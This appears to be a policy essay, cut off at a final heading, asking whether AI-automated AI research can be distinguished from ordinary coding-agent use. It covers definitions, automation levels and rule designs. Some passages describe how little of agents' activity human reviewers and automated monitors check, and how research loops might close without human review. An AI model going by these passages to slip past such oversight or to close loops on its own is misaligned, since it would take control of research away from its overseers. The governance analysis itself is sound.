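# Whether automated AI research can be separated from ordinary AI use

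## What automated AI research is, and what a rule would have to name

Automated AI research is research and development on artificial intelligence that AI systems carry out, with varying degrees of human direction. It includes any scientific or engineering work that makes AI systems more capable, from writing the code that trains a model to deciding which experiment to run next. At the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, AI systems now write most of the code and do a growing share of the research. There have since been proposals to limit, report on or ban this work. Each needs a definition of what it covers, which is hard to write because millions of programmers use the same AI systems for ordinary jobs such as repairing a website or speeding up a slow program.

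### How a model is made

A model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a neural network: a very large collection of numbers, plus a program that uses them to predict the next fragment of a text. Making a new one starts with data. Engineers gather text, code and images, throw out duplicates and junk, and convert the rest into a form that chips can process. Then comes pretraining. The network works through the data guessing each next fragment, and after every batch a training program adjusts the numbers so that the guesses would have been slightly better. Researchers follow the run through its "loss", a running measure of error. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes loss as a measure of how well a raw model compresses the information in text. (Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes Claude.)

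Pretraining produces a model that continues text fluently but does not reliably do what people ask. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and a program, a person, or another model scores the attempts. Training then strengthens the behavior that scored well. Kaplan says the things models learn at this stage include solving science problems, writing code, and being a helpful and honest assistant. The practice tasks come in "environments", which are small simulated workplaces with a built-in scoring rule. Throughout, researchers run evaluations, which test what the model can do, to decide which training recipe to use in a larger run.

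AI research depends on a lot of infrastructure: thousands of chips, software that splits the work among them, schedulers that decide whose job runs when, and data loaders, which feed training data to the chips fast enough to keep them busy. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described its own process in a September 2026 post. *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, by 龙玥 on a Chinese financial news site, summarises the steps as proposing an improvement, designing an evaluation, writing infrastructure, testing at scale, catching errors or unsafe behaviour in training, and adding whatever worked to the main training run. A delay at any step can slow all the others, so routine infrastructure repair is also AI research and development, at least when it is done at a company developing AI.

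### Where AI agents now help

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Agents and simpler AI tools now help at every stage just described. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports the findings of a closed workshop on the subject, held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Language models were already filtering training data and grading answers on a massive scale, work that once needed human judgement. One employee of a frontier developer described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new reinforcement-learning environments, far more than he could have built alone.

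Google DeepMind announced in May 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system was using Gemini models to write and select candidate algorithms for data-centre scheduling, chip design and AI training. This example comes from 虎嗅's *当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI begins to build itself", 2026), a Chinese commentary on self-improving AI. According to the commentary, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex also helped monitor and debug training.

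Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a case that better illustrates the daily work. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text about the incident and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one environment setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would normally have needed two to three days.

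By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged, but the company warns that counting lines overstates the gain in productivity. By mid-August, according to 龙玥, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every human working day, though an agent can run for hours without making progress. The growth was strongest in research and infrastructure code, technical help and review, and the launching and debugging of runs. High-level planning, such as deciding what to work on or whether to stop, made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote, but this measure probably understates planning because a decision takes fewer words than a program. The *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute published on 30 November 2026 similarly reports that agents write code and carry out experiments, and that in some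 projects AI systems propose and test their own ideas, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

All this help does appear to speed up AI development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the change to AI. Readers cannot check these findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted material could be interpreted in several ways.

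### A broad definition and a narrow one

Toner and colleagues define automated AI research and development as "any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI R&D". They deliberately do not separate AI that assists a researcher from AI that replaces one, since real workflows mix the two. The definition covers nearly everything that might matter, but it also counts code completion used by an engineer at a frontier developer or by a chip designer at another company. The chip designer's use counts because Toner and colleagues include data collection and better hardware in AI research and development. By this definition, automated AI research is years old. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press in *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. Some observers at the CSET workshop considered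 this no more unusual than the move from machine code to modern programming languages.

Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" in a much more demanding sense, to mean an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", which could then do the same. Anthropic says that it has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable. AISI similarly uses the phrase for a process that needs no human intervention. But the Associated Press found that some AI companies use it whenever AI gives any feedback on improving a model. A ban that left the term undefined could therefore cover nearly everything a frontier developer does, or nothing that anyone yet does.

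Nearly all of the disputed activity falls between these definitions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, and the company released its own figures in September 2026. ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) reports that Claude contributed to about 90 percent of the company's research and development, doing large chunks of work under close direction. It led 26 percent, meaning that it could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervised. It did none of the work fully autonomously. The broad definition therefore covers about 90 percent of Anthropic's research, and the narrow one covers none. The share that Claude led rose from zero in February to 26 percent in August.

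One project in this middle ground is hard to classify. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed roughly 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves, though the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. People had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, so this was not recursive self-improvement. The broad definition may not cover it either, since that definition refers to improving capabilities and the project's aim was safety. But agents that can do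 this could presumably run a capabilities project in the same way.

Toner and colleagues rank AI research tasks roughly by how difficult they are for AI, starting with software and hardware engineering, then conducting experiments, coming up with ideas for them, and finally strategy and leadership. They concede that the categories overlap, because designing a new software system can take more skill than running a simple experiment. Under the five-tier scheme in the commentary on 虎嗅, ordinary research assistance needs no extra restriction, automatic optimisation toward a fixed goal needs isolation and logs, a system that does most of the research needs a licence, and full self-improvement without supervision is not allowed. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many observers see a great distance between agents that answer engineers'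 requests and agents that manage the whole research effort. That may be so, but it doesn't help a regulator decide where to draw a line between them.

### What a control needs

Any control needs a target, which is the harm or activity it exists to prevent, and a marker, which is the observable feature that determines what it covers. The two seldom match exactly. A speed limit has dangerous driving as its target and speed as its marker, because a roadside camera can measure speed but not danger. Most countries accept that the limit will catch a careful driver on an empty road, which is over-inclusion, and miss a drunk driver who stays under the limit, which is under-inclusion.

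It is somewhat unclear what a rule on automated AI research should target. Toner and colleagues give two reasons for concern: people may lose the ability to understand and control the research as AI does more of it, and faster progress leaves everyone less time to respond. Kaplan wants to avoid recursive self-improvement "without human oversight". Very fast research under close supervision could be acceptable to someone worried mostly about oversight, but not to someone worried about speed. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson, who directs AI security research at the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, asks two questions a rule-writer would have to answer: how to distinguish routine AI development from recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

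The more ordinary AI use there is that resembles automated AI research, the lower the rate of false positives a rule can tolerate. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, makes 2.6 million public commits (saved changes) a week on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. A marker that wrongly caught one in a hundred of those would flag 26,000 a week, before counting any private code. The division of labour between people and AI doesn't distinguish ordinary use from research either. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. OpenAI describes a similar split among its own researchers.

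Four markers are the main candidates:

- **Subject matter**: what the work is about, for instance code that trains models or experiments on how models learn.
- **Autonomy**: how much of the work AI does without a person deciding or checking.
- **Product**: what the work leaves behind, such as a new model, a training method or a paper.
- **Identity of the developer**: who is doing the work, whatever it happens to be.

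### One data loader, two buildings

Suppose a bank trains a fraud-detection model every night on the day's transactions. Its data loader reads the records from disk, shuffles them, groups them into batches and passes them to the chips. The loader is so slow that the chips are idle a fifth of the time, so an engineer asks an agent to make it faster. The agent times each step and finds that the program reads one file at a time. It rewrites the program to read several files at once and prepare the next batch in advance, then checks that the same records still come out in the same order. The engineer approves the change, and a job that took 100 minutes now takes 80.

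If a frontier developer makes the same request inside its training system, the agent finds the same fault and makes the same repair. A pretraining run that would have taken 100 days then takes 80, or the developer can do a quarter more training in the same 100 days. Anthropic tests each new model on a very similar task, giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

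A rule based on subject matter can separate the two cases only with outside information. A rule about software for training machine-learning models covers both, so the bank would have to file reports on its fraud detector. A rule about software for training general-purpose models covers only the developer, but the file the agent edits may not show what kind of model it will train. The size of the cluster and the nature of the data would indicate this, but an enforcer who has only the request and the code will not have that information.

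Autonomy is a worse criterion. In both buildings an engineer sets the goal, the agent chooses the method, and the engineer signs off, so any autonomy threshold would cover both cases or neither.

The product in each case is a patch of perhaps two hundred lines that speeds up a data loader. Inspecting the trained model does not help much, because the loader still delivers the same records in the same order, so the developer gets essentially the same model sooner. An inspector can weigh enriched uranium, and it is the same material in any warehouse, but the faster loader is a few pages of text whose importance depends on who runs it.

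The remaining option is a rule based on the developer's identity, which would classify each case immediately. But it would cover an agent that speeds up the developer's payroll system, unless the rule also specified subject matter. It would also miss an outside supplier that writes a fast loader and sells it to the developer.

Suppose instead that the engineer at the frontier developer asks only for a better model at the same cost. The agent decides to fix the loader, runs the trials, adopts the result and picks the next thing to try. Autonomy now sharply distinguishes this case from the bank's, though the edit to the loader may be identical. The difference lies in the series of decisions around the edit, which an enforcer could see only in records of who decided what. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that developers report such records, as an automation level from 0 to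 5 for each category of task, and flag any line of research in which AI leads every task.

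## The view that there is no line

Some researchers would generalize from the two data loaders and say that automated AI research is ordinary AI use in which the program happens to train an AI model. If they are right, no rule about the activity itself can work, and any rule would have to rely on something else, such as who employs the engineer. People reach this view for different reasons, and some of them would disagree about nearly everything else in AI.

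### A tool like earlier tools

CSET held its July 2025 workshop partly to explore a disagreement about what AI companies were already doing. Some observers saw the early stages of a self-improvement loop. Toner and colleagues report that others saw "a mundane extension of existing software tools", comparable to replacing paper with digital spreadsheets. This second group emphasized that people still ran the workflows and used the AI tools within them.

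Many of the practices that Toner and colleagues describe look mundane. New data scientists at Anthropic give Claude Code all of their team's code and ask which data sources feed which dashboards. Security engineers give it error traces during incidents, and problems that used to take 10 to 15 minutes of reading by hand now take about a third as long. Engineers at an insurance company could do the same things, and presumably many do.

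The mundane reading also depends on the bottlenecks in AI research. Toner and colleagues adapted two diagrams of these from Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton computer scientist who took part in the workshop. The first applies Amdahl's law, the computer science principle that speeding up part of a process helps only as much as the remaining parts allow. If writing code and running experiments take up 60 percent of a research project, and AI makes both ten times faster, the project takes 46 percent of the original time, so it runs a little over twice as fast. Even if AI did that work instantly, the project would still take 40 percent of the original time. In the second diagram, researchers keep discovering that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. Progress may be very fast, but people remain central to it.

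Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, also at Princeton, hold a broader position from which this follows. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as a separate, highly autonomous species. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, points out that they never claimed AI was boring or unimportant. Their thesis concerns AI in general, so applying it to AI research is an inference, but a small one, since nobody describes a power station that runs its own pumps on electricity as electricity improving itself.

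Someone can hold the no-line view and still expect dramatic progress. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, from the technologist Eric Drexler's newsletter AI Prospects, treats the comprehensive automation of research tasks as only a matter of time. Drexler sees this happening through a collection of specialised tools that take over routine tasks and make new ones feasible, while researchers join the tools into longer automated workflows, rather than through a single entity modifying itself. The process he describes has no obvious point at which ordinary tool use stops.

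### Researchers who work near the border

The question became practical in June 2026, when Anthropic limited Claude Fable 5's help with "frontier LLM development" (LLM stands for large language model), at first without telling users (Fortune, 2026). Several AI researchers objected that the line between this work and other AI research was extremely blurry, if it existed at all. Many AI safety researchers could not tell whether the limits covered their own projects, because training a model on safer data or studying what happens inside it involves much of the same code as making a more capable model.

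Nathan Lambert, who builds open models (which anyone can download and modify), wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could not trust the best model in the world for his own professional work. He also thinks that recursive self-improvement "isn't quite the right mental model" for where progress goes next, though he sees no immediate barriers in training. He has an interest here, since a restriction on frontier development could slow his own projects. He could still be right about the line between AI research and ordinary use, and people who work close to it are best placed to notice if it doesn't exist.

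### The argument in steps

Put together, the case runs roughly as follows:

1. AI researchers use the same agents as other programmers.
2. They ask those agents for the same kinds of work.
3. A request does not show what the work is for.
4. Any general improvement in AI coding speeds up AI research as a side effect.
5. So a rule broad enough to catch AI research will also catch most programming.

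The claim that AI researchers use the same tools as everyone else is mostly true. Willison (2026), a programmer and widely read blogger, observed that coding agents took off at OpenAI in 2026 much as they did everywhere else. OpenAI's chart shows the median researcher's daily spending on agents rising from almost nothing in February to around $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the steep climb from late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the researchers were using a familiar kind of tool with a better model inside it. Toner and colleagues also found that companies often use new models internally before releasing them. But this difference in access lasts only until release, and it does not help anyone recognise the research itself.

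The claim that AI research and ordinary use involve the same requests holds up well for engineering. Willison transcribed a video for investors in which Anthropic describes moving Claude onto AMD chips. Similar moves used to take dozens of engineers several months. Claude Mythos did this one in three days, writing or adapting nearly all of the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a chip. The move lets Anthropic use more hardware, which matters a great deal to an AI company. But programmers also write kernels for video games and weather forecasts, and their requests look much alike.

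The claim is weaker for research in the stricter sense. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each question. They then asked the original researchers to grade the results. The agents did all of the engineering without help, but both of their papers were clear rejections. The sample is tiny, the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and developers have since released stronger models than Claude Opus 4.8, which the main runs used.

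This result partly supports the no-line view, since it suggests that AI contributes to AI research mostly by doing the same engineering that programmers everywhere ask for. But it also suggests that AI research includes other work, such as choosing hypotheses and recognising when an approach has failed. A request to do that work for a question about language models does not look much like a request to repair a website. If agents get better at such work, researchers will delegate more of it, and the share of requests that look distinctive should rise. The resemblance to ordinary use may therefore be temporary.

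**Hidden purpose.** A short request, such as "make this function faster", reveals almost nothing about its purpose, but an agent that works for hours inside a customer's systems sees much more. When Claude traced Anthropic's crashing training jobs to a debugging flag, it had access to the computing cluster, and most people who saw tens of thousands of training jobs would infer that the customer was developing AI. A customer can hide the purpose by handing over one file at a time, but the agent then knows less and gives worse help. This loss of quality probably grows as agents take on longer tasks.

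It is hard to dispute that making AI better at ordinary work also speeds up AI research. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI help with writing code, though with substantial uncertainty. A company that trains its agent only on building websites will probably end up with an agent that is also better at fixing data loaders. A rule on AI research therefore cannot stop all of the acceleration that AI causes, but the research may still be possible to identify. Similarly, governments license rifle makers even though better machine tools help both rifle makers and bicycle makers.

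**Catching most programming.** The conclusion that a rule would catch most programming follows only if the rule judges requests by their content and is meant to miss nothing. A less ambitious rule can be much narrower. Anthropic estimated that its limits on Fable 5 would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, although that figure doesn't measure how much frontier development the limits would have missed. The argument does support a trade-off. A rule based on content can leave ordinary programmers alone or catch nearly all AI research, but there is good reason to doubt that it can do both.

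### Whether clear cases are enough

The main reply is that a blurred boundary still leaves clear cases. No particular minute separates day from night, yet noon is day and midnight is night. The bank's fraud detector is clearly ordinary use. At the other end, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes systems that could handle the entire development cycle, from formulating research questions to testing and refining new AI systems. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the policy writer Dean Ball predicted in February 2026 that the effective workforces of frontier companies would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, mostly AI systems whose only objective would be to make themselves smarter. Even if the forecast proves wrong, the work it describes is clearly different from that of an engineer at a bank.

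Eryk Salvaggio disputes how clear this case is by asking what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. Much of the recent progress in coding comes from a training method in which a program checks the model's answers and training strengthens whatever led to a correct one. The method suits code because tests can show whether code works. Salvaggio accepts that the gains are real but denies that they imply progress on the other abilities a model would need to improve itself. Agents with the same training also tend to settle on the same tasks and ideas, so a closed loop of them may keep amplifying its own output, like a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker. The loop needs new input, which Salvaggio thinks a model cannot currently produce equally well for every part of itself.

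Salvaggio's evidence is the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, in which the agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. Salvaggio would expect agents to do well when they have a numerical score to improve, so this view is consistent with the result of Anthropic's safety project, where Claude agents with such a score closed 97 percent of the gap.

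The question about the "self" has a fairly good answer. According to a footnote in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the word is purely structural. It means that the process of improvement acts on itself, and "auto-improvement" would work equally well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise allows the loop to run through agents, people, automated evaluators and computers, with no single AI rewriting its own code. On this reading, the "self" is the whole research operation, so the concept still makes sense. But this also partly supports the no-line view, because an engineer's ordinary request to fix a data loader can then be part of the loop, and inspecting that request will not reveal whether the loop exists.

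Measuring the operation as a whole could reveal whether AI improvement has become self-sustaining. The model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses three quantities: how much of each gain in AI capability carries through the development pipeline into greater research productivity, how much harder further improvement becomes as models advance, and how long each gain takes to feed back into research. A simpler calculation shows why such quantities matter. If each improvement leads to another half as large, an initial gain of 10 points brings 5 more, then 2.5, and the total never passes 20. If each improvement leads to one 10 percent larger, the gains are 10, 11, 12.1 and keep growing. Engineers at two companies could type identical requests even if one company were in the first situation and the other in the second.

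This defines the clear case and explains why more AI participation alone does not establish it. Claude's rise from leading none of Anthropic's research to leading 26 percent is compatible with either situation. Measurement is not yet good, however. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the technical literature, Chen (2026) calls measurement good enough for governance the field's "most underpopulated niche".

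### Enforcement happens at the boundary

Defenders of the no-line view can accept that clear cases exist but argue that they are of little use to an enforcer. Disputes arise over the many cases in between, such as when agents do much of the work under human supervision, or when a safety researcher retrains a model. The extreme case, full automation, does not exist yet, and a regulator who waits for it may have little time to act. Toner and colleagues warn that evidence of progress on the hardest research tasks may not appear until shortly before full automation. The Institute for Security and Technology launched a research programme on self-improvement with an $875,000 grant, citing as one reason the lack of agreed signals for when such behaviour should trigger closer monitoring.

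Vagueness alone is a poor objection, because lawmakers often handle it by choosing a point. Many traffic codes require headlights from sunset, and no one thinks the codes defective because dusk is gradual. But anyone can look up when the sun sets, and a driver who turns on the lights too early loses nothing. A rule on AI research has neither advantage so far. Its enforcer has no comparable reference to check, and mistakes harm the people wrongly restricted. After Anthropic made its restriction visible, one Fable 5 user reported being switched to a weaker model while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper.

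The no-line view is strongest as the testable claim that nothing an enforcer can easily observe distinguishes AI research from other programming.

### What would refute the view

A blind sorting test could refute the view that there is no line. Someone would collect agent sessions from research staff at a frontier developer and from equally skilled programmers at companies that train no general models, remove the names, and ask expert reviewers or a classifier to separate them. Suppose the sorters caught most of the research sessions and misfiled only one ordinary session in 100,000. At that rate, a week of Claude Code's public commits would produce only 26 false alarms. The argument needs the two kinds of requests to look alike, and this result would show that their purpose is visible. The result would also have to hold once users knew about the test and had reason to disguise their work.

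A high measured gain from AI to AI research would not refute the view in the same way. It would show that the research has unusual consequences, which many people who hold the view could accept, but the enforcer would be no better able to tell the research apart from ordinary AI use.

The sorters might also correctly classify sessions in which agents choose hypotheses and design experiments, but fail with work on kernels and data loaders. The line would then divide AI research itself, and much of the work that makes models better would count as ordinary use.

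## The view that subject matter or autonomy draws the line

If the sorters in such a test could recognise only some research sessions, a rule could still cover those. Some people therefore think that AI research has a core that a rule can define, though they accept that a request to fix a data loader looks the same everywhere. Some define this core by subject matter, such as the systems that pretrain large models, and others by how much of the work people still direct.

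### Naming the object

A line based on subject matter would most obviously cover pretraining systems, the infrastructure that keeps a training run going across thousands of chips, and the design of AI chips. Very few users of coding agents ever work on any of these. A bank that trains a fraud detector every night, for example, has no reason to change how a language model learns from text. Anthropic took roughly this approach when it limited Claude Fable 5's help with "frontier LLM development".

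People can list much of what the work consists of, which supports this version. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing it took to develop each one. But a rule would also have to cover innovations that nobody has thought of yet, so it would need to name the whole field, which includes students who train tiny language models on a single graphics card.

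The natural fix is to limit the rule to pretraining research that uses more than a certain amount of computing power. This would exempt the students, but Barnett's results suggest it would also miss a lot of innovation. Only some of the innovations used significant resources (among those, the requirements doubled every year), and Barnett concluded that caps on computing power alone probably wouldn't slow this kind of innovation dramatically.

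Pretraining is also only one stage of making a model. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. A rule that covered only pretraining would miss that stage too, so a developer could put all its agents to work on reinforcement-learning environments without being covered. If the rule also covered reinforcement learning, it would apply to a retailer that trains a small open model to answer customers' questions. Chip design has a similar problem, since an engineer lays out memory and wiring for an AI chip in much the same way as for a phone chip.

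There is some evidence on how well subject matter sorts AI research when the text is easy to read. Chen and two co-authors surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 in which AI systems take part in their own improvement. They arranged the papers along two axes, which happen to match the two versions of the view. The first axis is what the system improves, and it has four categories:

- **Its behavior in use** (393 papers). The system revises its own answers, say, or rewrites the prompts, tools and memory around the model.
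- **Its training** (340 papers). The system generates data or scores that then change the model itself.
- **Its evaluator** (318 papers). The system improves whatever decides which outputs count as better.
- **The research process** (139 papers). The system does AI research, from proposing hypotheses to running experiments.

The other 60 papers are on theory, limits and safety. So a rule on "self-improvement" would cover agents that reread their own drafts, which is ordinary use, while a rule on automated research would cover about 11 percent of this literature.

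Chen and co-authors sorted the papers mainly by applying keyword rules to titles and abstracts, and one person corrected the mistakes. They also mapped the papers so that those with similar abstracts are close together. On this map, the papers on automated research form a coherent region, while the three larger categories overlap. I take this as modest support for the subject-matter version, because papers on automated research seem to have their own vocabulary.

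Abstracts are an easy case, though, because their authors want readers to know the subject. Even so, roughly 54 of the 379 papers found by a supplementary search were only loosely on topic. The subject is harder to identify when an engineer asks for a faster kernel, because the request doesn't include it.

### Six levels of human direction

The autonomy version draws the line by who makes the decisions, whatever the subject matter. It fits the worry about recursive self-improvement "without human oversight" better than a list of topics does, because the same experiment can run with close supervision or with none.

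The usual scale comes from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI divided a frontier developer's work into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Other writers label these ratings AL0 to AL5, for "automation level". The right-hand column below applies each level to the slow data loader.

| Level | What AI does | The slow data loader |
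|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing | The engineer finds and fixes the fault alone. |
| AL1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing of text, which change neither how the work happens nor who does it | A chatbot reminds the engineer of a function's name. |
| AL2, assists | Meaningful help with parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | The engineer finds the fault and asks AI to draft the new code. |
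| AL3, collaborates | Large chunks of the task under close direction, while a person makes the calls and joins the pieces | The engineer decides that the program should read several files at once, AI rewrites that part, and the engineer fits it in. |
| AL4, leads | Most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects course and approves the output | The engineer asks for a faster loader. The agent finds the fault, repairs it and tests the repair, and the engineer approves. |
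| AL5, autonomous | The whole task, with little or no human involvement | The agent notices the idle chips, repairs the loader and puts the change into use. |

By this scale, the repair was AL4 both at the bank and at the frontier developer, which is why autonomy alone couldn't separate them.

Epoch AI calls the ratings "quite subjective" and designed them to help forecast automation, not to serve as the basis for a rule. The boundary between AL3 and AL4 looks especially unclear, since two raters could easily disagree about whether "make this loader faster" is a high-level request or close direction.

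### Anthropic's reported shares

Anthropic used this scale for the figures it published in September. In August, 26 percent of its research was at AL4, meaning Claude led it, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the research was at AL3 or above, so close to two thirds was at AL3 itself. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) gives the starting point as 1 percent in March, which hardly changes the trend.

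Anthropic arrived at these shares partly by using an AI model as a judge. According to 박정환's Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), outsiders would need a common method across companies to verify them, as well as a check of the judge by a third party or another company's model. The check matters because AI judges are swayed by the order and length of what they read and tend to favor their own output, according to research cited in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026). That last bias could have affected the shares if the judge was a version of Claude, since it would have been rating Claude's contribution.

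The rise is probably more reliable than any single figure. If Anthropic used a biased judge in the same way in both months, both levels could be wrong, but the bias would be unlikely to produce a rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent if there had been no real change. A change in the mix of tasks could still account for part of the rise. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal data so that they can monitor these measures.

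The 26 percent is also a share of "AI R&D work", so Anthropic must have decided what counted as AI research before it could rate any of it. The autonomy version therefore relies on the subject-matter version, at least for its denominator. Deciding what counts is easier inside a company that mainly builds AI models than across the economy.

A high automation level doesn't necessarily mean a large effect on progress, either. According to Globaia's online summary of METR's assessment, Anthropic's recent speedup comes mainly from AI helping researchers. AI on its own cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers describe "signs of life". A rule that began at AL5 would have covered none of the work behind the speedup.

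An AL4 threshold would create a different problem by catching a lot of safety research. In one week in July, safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's computing power for AI research, but 12 percent of the computing power for research that AI led. Anthropic counted work that served both safety and capabilities as capabilities work, so the true shares may be higher.

### Execution, review and decisions

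Assigning a single level of autonomy to a whole task can obscure differences between kinds of control. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a November 2026 report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses "handoff" to mean the gradual delegation of AI research to agents working inside the companies, and divides it into execution, review and decision-making.

**Execution** is the work of writing research code, generating and filtering training data, and supplying the scores in reinforcement learning. Its automation is nearly complete. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90 percent of the code Anthropic merged, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday.

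**Review** means checking what agents do, both for harmful behavior and for quality. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million. People on the safety side read about 50 a week. These figures cover monitoring for misbehavior, and engineers also read some of the code that agents write for them, but dedicated human reviewers see very little of the activity.

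**Decision-making** has two parts. Direction-setting is choosing which questions to investigate and which experiments to run. Authorization is approving steps that would be costly or hard to reverse, such as a large training run or a model release. People still do most of the direction-setting and keep authorization for themselves, so decision-making is the least advanced of the three. The report compares an agent told to make kernels faster with an automated researcher that designs new kinds of models. The kernel agent's decisions can affect only how efficiently models run, while the researcher's could shape how its successor is trained and tested.

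Decision-making looks like the most useful of the three for a rule. A threshold on execution would now cover almost everything a frontier developer does, along with a great deal of ordinary programming. People still make most of the decisions about which experiment to run next, so a change there would be significant. Decision-making also bears most directly on whether people control where the research goes.

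### Closing the loop

The second axis in Chen's survey is who or what validates an improvement. With a human *in* the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human *on* the loop, a test suite or another model automatically evaluates whether a change helped, and people audit the results and control what goes into use. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers belong in the middle group. This may be weak evidence about frontier developers, since outsiders see only what the companies publish, and the most advanced work is the most likely to stay private.

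Apollo Research uses a looser test, under which the loop is closed when every task in a line of research is at AL4 or above. At AL4, a person still approves the output. Suppose agents choose the experiments, run them, interpret the results and pick the next ones, and a manager signs off each week. The loop is closed by Apollo's test but not by Chen's. Apollo's test seems better for a rule because a company can't avoid it just by adding a signature.

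Neither subject matter nor autonomy is enough to identify frontier research. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) includes a census of 45 published systems that improve themselves and measure the result on a benchmark. Of these, 31 worked toward a target that a machine can check, such as a set of software tests, and 14 toward a more open one, such as a reward from a simulated environment. The bank could run a similar loop, with an agent that adjusts the fraud detector every night against the latest confirmed frauds, but nobody proposing limits on automated AI research has that in mind. A workable criterion would have to combine subject matter and autonomy, and cover closed loops that improve general-purpose models or the research that produces them.

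Chen and co-authors would add a further condition, that the system can change the standard it improves against. They call this open-ended self-improvement and distinguish it from bounded self-refinement, in which the outside standard is fixed. They think the safety stakes are concentrated in open-ended self-improvement. By this distinction, Anthropic's experiment with weak supervisors was bounded, no matter how freely the agents worked, because people had written the scoring rubric.

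They also admit that their grid has no place to record that one system made several improvements. If a system improved its answers, then its evaluator, then its research methods, the grid would show three separate improvements. A regulator who checked projects one at a time could also miss the connection.

### Where to put the threshold

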